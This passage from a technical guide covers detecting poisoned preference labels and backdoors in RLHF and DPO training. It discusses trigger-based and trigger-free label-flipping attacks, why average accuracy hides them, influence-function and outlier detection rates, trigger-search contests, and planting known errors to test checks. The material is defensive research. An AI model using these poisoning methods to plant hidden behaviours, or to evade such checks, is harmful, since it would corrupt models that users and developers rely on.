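*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, which uses features inside a language model to find concepts that are more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. This is especially useful for DPO because it shows what a policy would learn from the data before there is one to test. The researchers also poisoned 5% of their own data to test whether they could suppress the planted traits, but they did not measure how reliably the method would have found them.

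### Inspecting the reward model

In RLHF, the team can test the trained reward model and repair the data if it fails, all before starting PPO. The team can score any pair of responses this way, including harmful ones that the policy would almost never write. DPO's implicit reward allows the same test, but only once a policy has started training.

A team using DPO could train a reward model on its preference pairs purely as a test. If the reward model does poorly, that would be a good reason to stop, but a good result is weaker evidence because a DPO policy may generalise differently from the same labels.

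Average accuracy is a poor way to detect manipulation in either case. Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model ranked 73.1% of ordinary test pairs correctly without poisoning, 74.5% with 0.5% poisoning and 74.1% with 10%. Those prompts had no trigger, so the poisoning did not lower accuracy. Attacks without a trigger can be just as hard to detect. If a topic makes up 1% of the test and the model's accuracy on it falls from 75% to 25%, the average drops by half a percentage point, which is less than the difference of about one point that chance alone produces with 2,200 test pairs.

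Testing on a random part of the collected data can be even worse, because the test labels are then poisoned too. At 5% poisoning, the backdoored model agrees with about 72% of the flipped labels on triggered prompts, compared with about 27% for a clean model. The backdoored model would therefore score about two points higher overall than the clean one.

The team should report accuracy and reward margins separately for each sensitive topic, using labels from people it trusts. With fifty trusted pairs on a topic, it can detect a fall in accuracy from 75% to 50%. This check can't detect manipulation on topics the team doesn't test.

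### Tracing a bad result to its labels

When a test fails, influence functions can help find the labels responsible. They estimate how much the loss on a trusted validation set would change if one training pair had slightly more weight. Pairs that would raise the loss may have corrupted labels.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions could detect flipped labels in reward models' training data of 15,000 pairs. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment and 4.17% to favour flattering answers in another. The AUC, which is the probability that a flipped pair ranks as more suspicious than an unflipped one, was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. Standard outlier detectors scored about 0.6, and guessing would score 0.5.

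The method also found mistakes in the original data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. Among 100 random pairs, only 13 were mislabelled. A validation set of 50 pairs was enough, but it had to resemble the training data and target the suspected bias. The AUC fell to 0.62 when the validation pairs came from another dataset. Preparing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, after which each new validation set took under two minutes, so a team can test many suspicions quickly.

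The team can do the same calculation with the DPO loss, but must first train a policy, and Min and colleagues tested only reward models. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler method for DPO, which was to train a policy, remove the pairs whose labels its implicit reward contradicted or only weakly supported, and train again. This doubled the computation needed for training. The win rate against the model before preference training rose from 58% to 63% on summarisation but fell from 60% to 55% on dialogue. Like the robust losses that rely on the model's own ranking, this method makes the policy worse if the first policy has already learned the flipped labels.

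Results on other kinds of data give a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of attacks on image generators, the best statistical detector found 6.4% of poisoned pairs when it wrongly flagged 1% of clean pairs, and 23.8% when it wrongly flagged 5%. *f-INE* (2025) estimates influence while allowing for randomness in training. In a test on instruction data that contained biased examples about a politician, its ranking placed more than 60% of those examples in the top fifth. The table applies these rates to 212 poisoned pairs out of 42,537.

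| Method | Pairs to review | Poisoned pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector, 1% false alarms | 437 | 14 |
| Outlier detector, 5% false alarms | 2,167 | 50 |
| *f-INE*, top fifth | 8,507 | at least 127 |
| Random fifth | 8,507 | 42 |

None of these would clean the dataset alone. They could tell a human reviewer where to start.

A good detection score doesn't guarantee a safer model either. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) compared two detectors on an image classifier with a backdoor. The detector with the slightly higher AUC, 0.959 against 0.951, found about half as many poisoned examples as the other. After the suspected examples were removed and the model was retrained, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time with that detector and 26% with the other. AUC depends on the ranking of the whole dataset, but a team removes only the examples at the top. Retraining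 the model and testing it again is a more reliable way to choose between detectors than comparing their AUCs.

### Testing the finished policy

Tests on ordinary prompts can also miss a backdoor in the trained model, as Fu and colleagues found with DPO. The team should focus its tests on topics an attacker would care about and sample several answers to each prompt.

Searching for an unknown trigger is harder, but not hopeless. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five 7B models trained by RLHF with 25% of the pairs poisoned. The models' combined safety score was 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. Seven of the 12 entries scored below zero, and the best reached −33.4.

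The contestants had advantages that a real team lacks. They knew that every model had a backdoor, they had a clean reward model, and the poisoning rate was very high. The two best entries also looked for the tokens whose embeddings (the vectors that represent pieces of text) differed most across the five models. A team could make its own set of related models to compare by training each on labels from a different group of annotators. But the comparison fails if training leaves the embeddings unchanged, as LoRA usually does.

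One search found a phrase that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but made the model more harmful than the trigger did. A successful search may therefore reveal an ordinary weakness rather than an attack.

The team can also compare the policy with one trained only on trusted labels, which doesn't require guessing a trigger. Since the trusted set will be smaller, the team should train another model on a random sample of the other labels that is the same size as the trusted set. Otherwise it can't tell whether a difference comes from who labelled the data or from how much there was. With RLHF, the team can start by comparing reward models, without running PPO, but with DPO each comparison requires training another policy.

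### Planting known errors

A team can't tell how many bad labels its checks miss unless it knows which labels are bad. Yeh and Li didn't know this, so they could judge cleaning methods only by the models trained on the cleaned data. A team can solve this problem by corrupting a known share of the labels in a copy of its dataset.

The team should plant errors that an outsider could introduce. If labellers only choose between responses, the team should flip labels on one topic. If users also write prompts, it should test a backdoor too. The target behaviour should be harmless, to keep the trial safe, and rare in the policy's output, because PPO more readily reinforces behaviours that the policy already produces easily.

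The corrupted pairs should go into the normal training run. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) does this by reproducing the DPO stage of an existing pipeline with some of the original data changed, for example by flipping labels. According to its title, results from interpretability tools depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model. A check that finds errors added in a short, separate training run may therefore miss the same errors in a real run. The researchers later found many duplicates in one of their datasets. Duplicates act like extra epochs, so it is worth removing them before training.

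Poisoning rates of 0%, 0.5%, 2% and 5% would cover the range of published thresholds. Testing two kinds of error with three random seeds would take 21 runs for each method. RLHF and DPO should use the same corrupted files, each with the settings the team plans to use. The people running the checks shouldn't know which labels are false.

The team should record how many planted errors each check finds, how many correct labels it flags, and how much the reward model and the final policies change. It should then remove the flagged labels, retrain and measure again. With 212 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is accurate to within about seven percentage points. For RLHF, the trial also shows how much corruption passes from the reward model to the policy. That result holds only for the settings tested, so the team should run a new trial if it lowers $\beta$ or adds a second epoch of PPO.

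The trial measures only the attacks the team thought to imitate, and an outsider may choose labels more cleverly. The original labels could also already contain an attack, so the run with no planted errors may not be clean.
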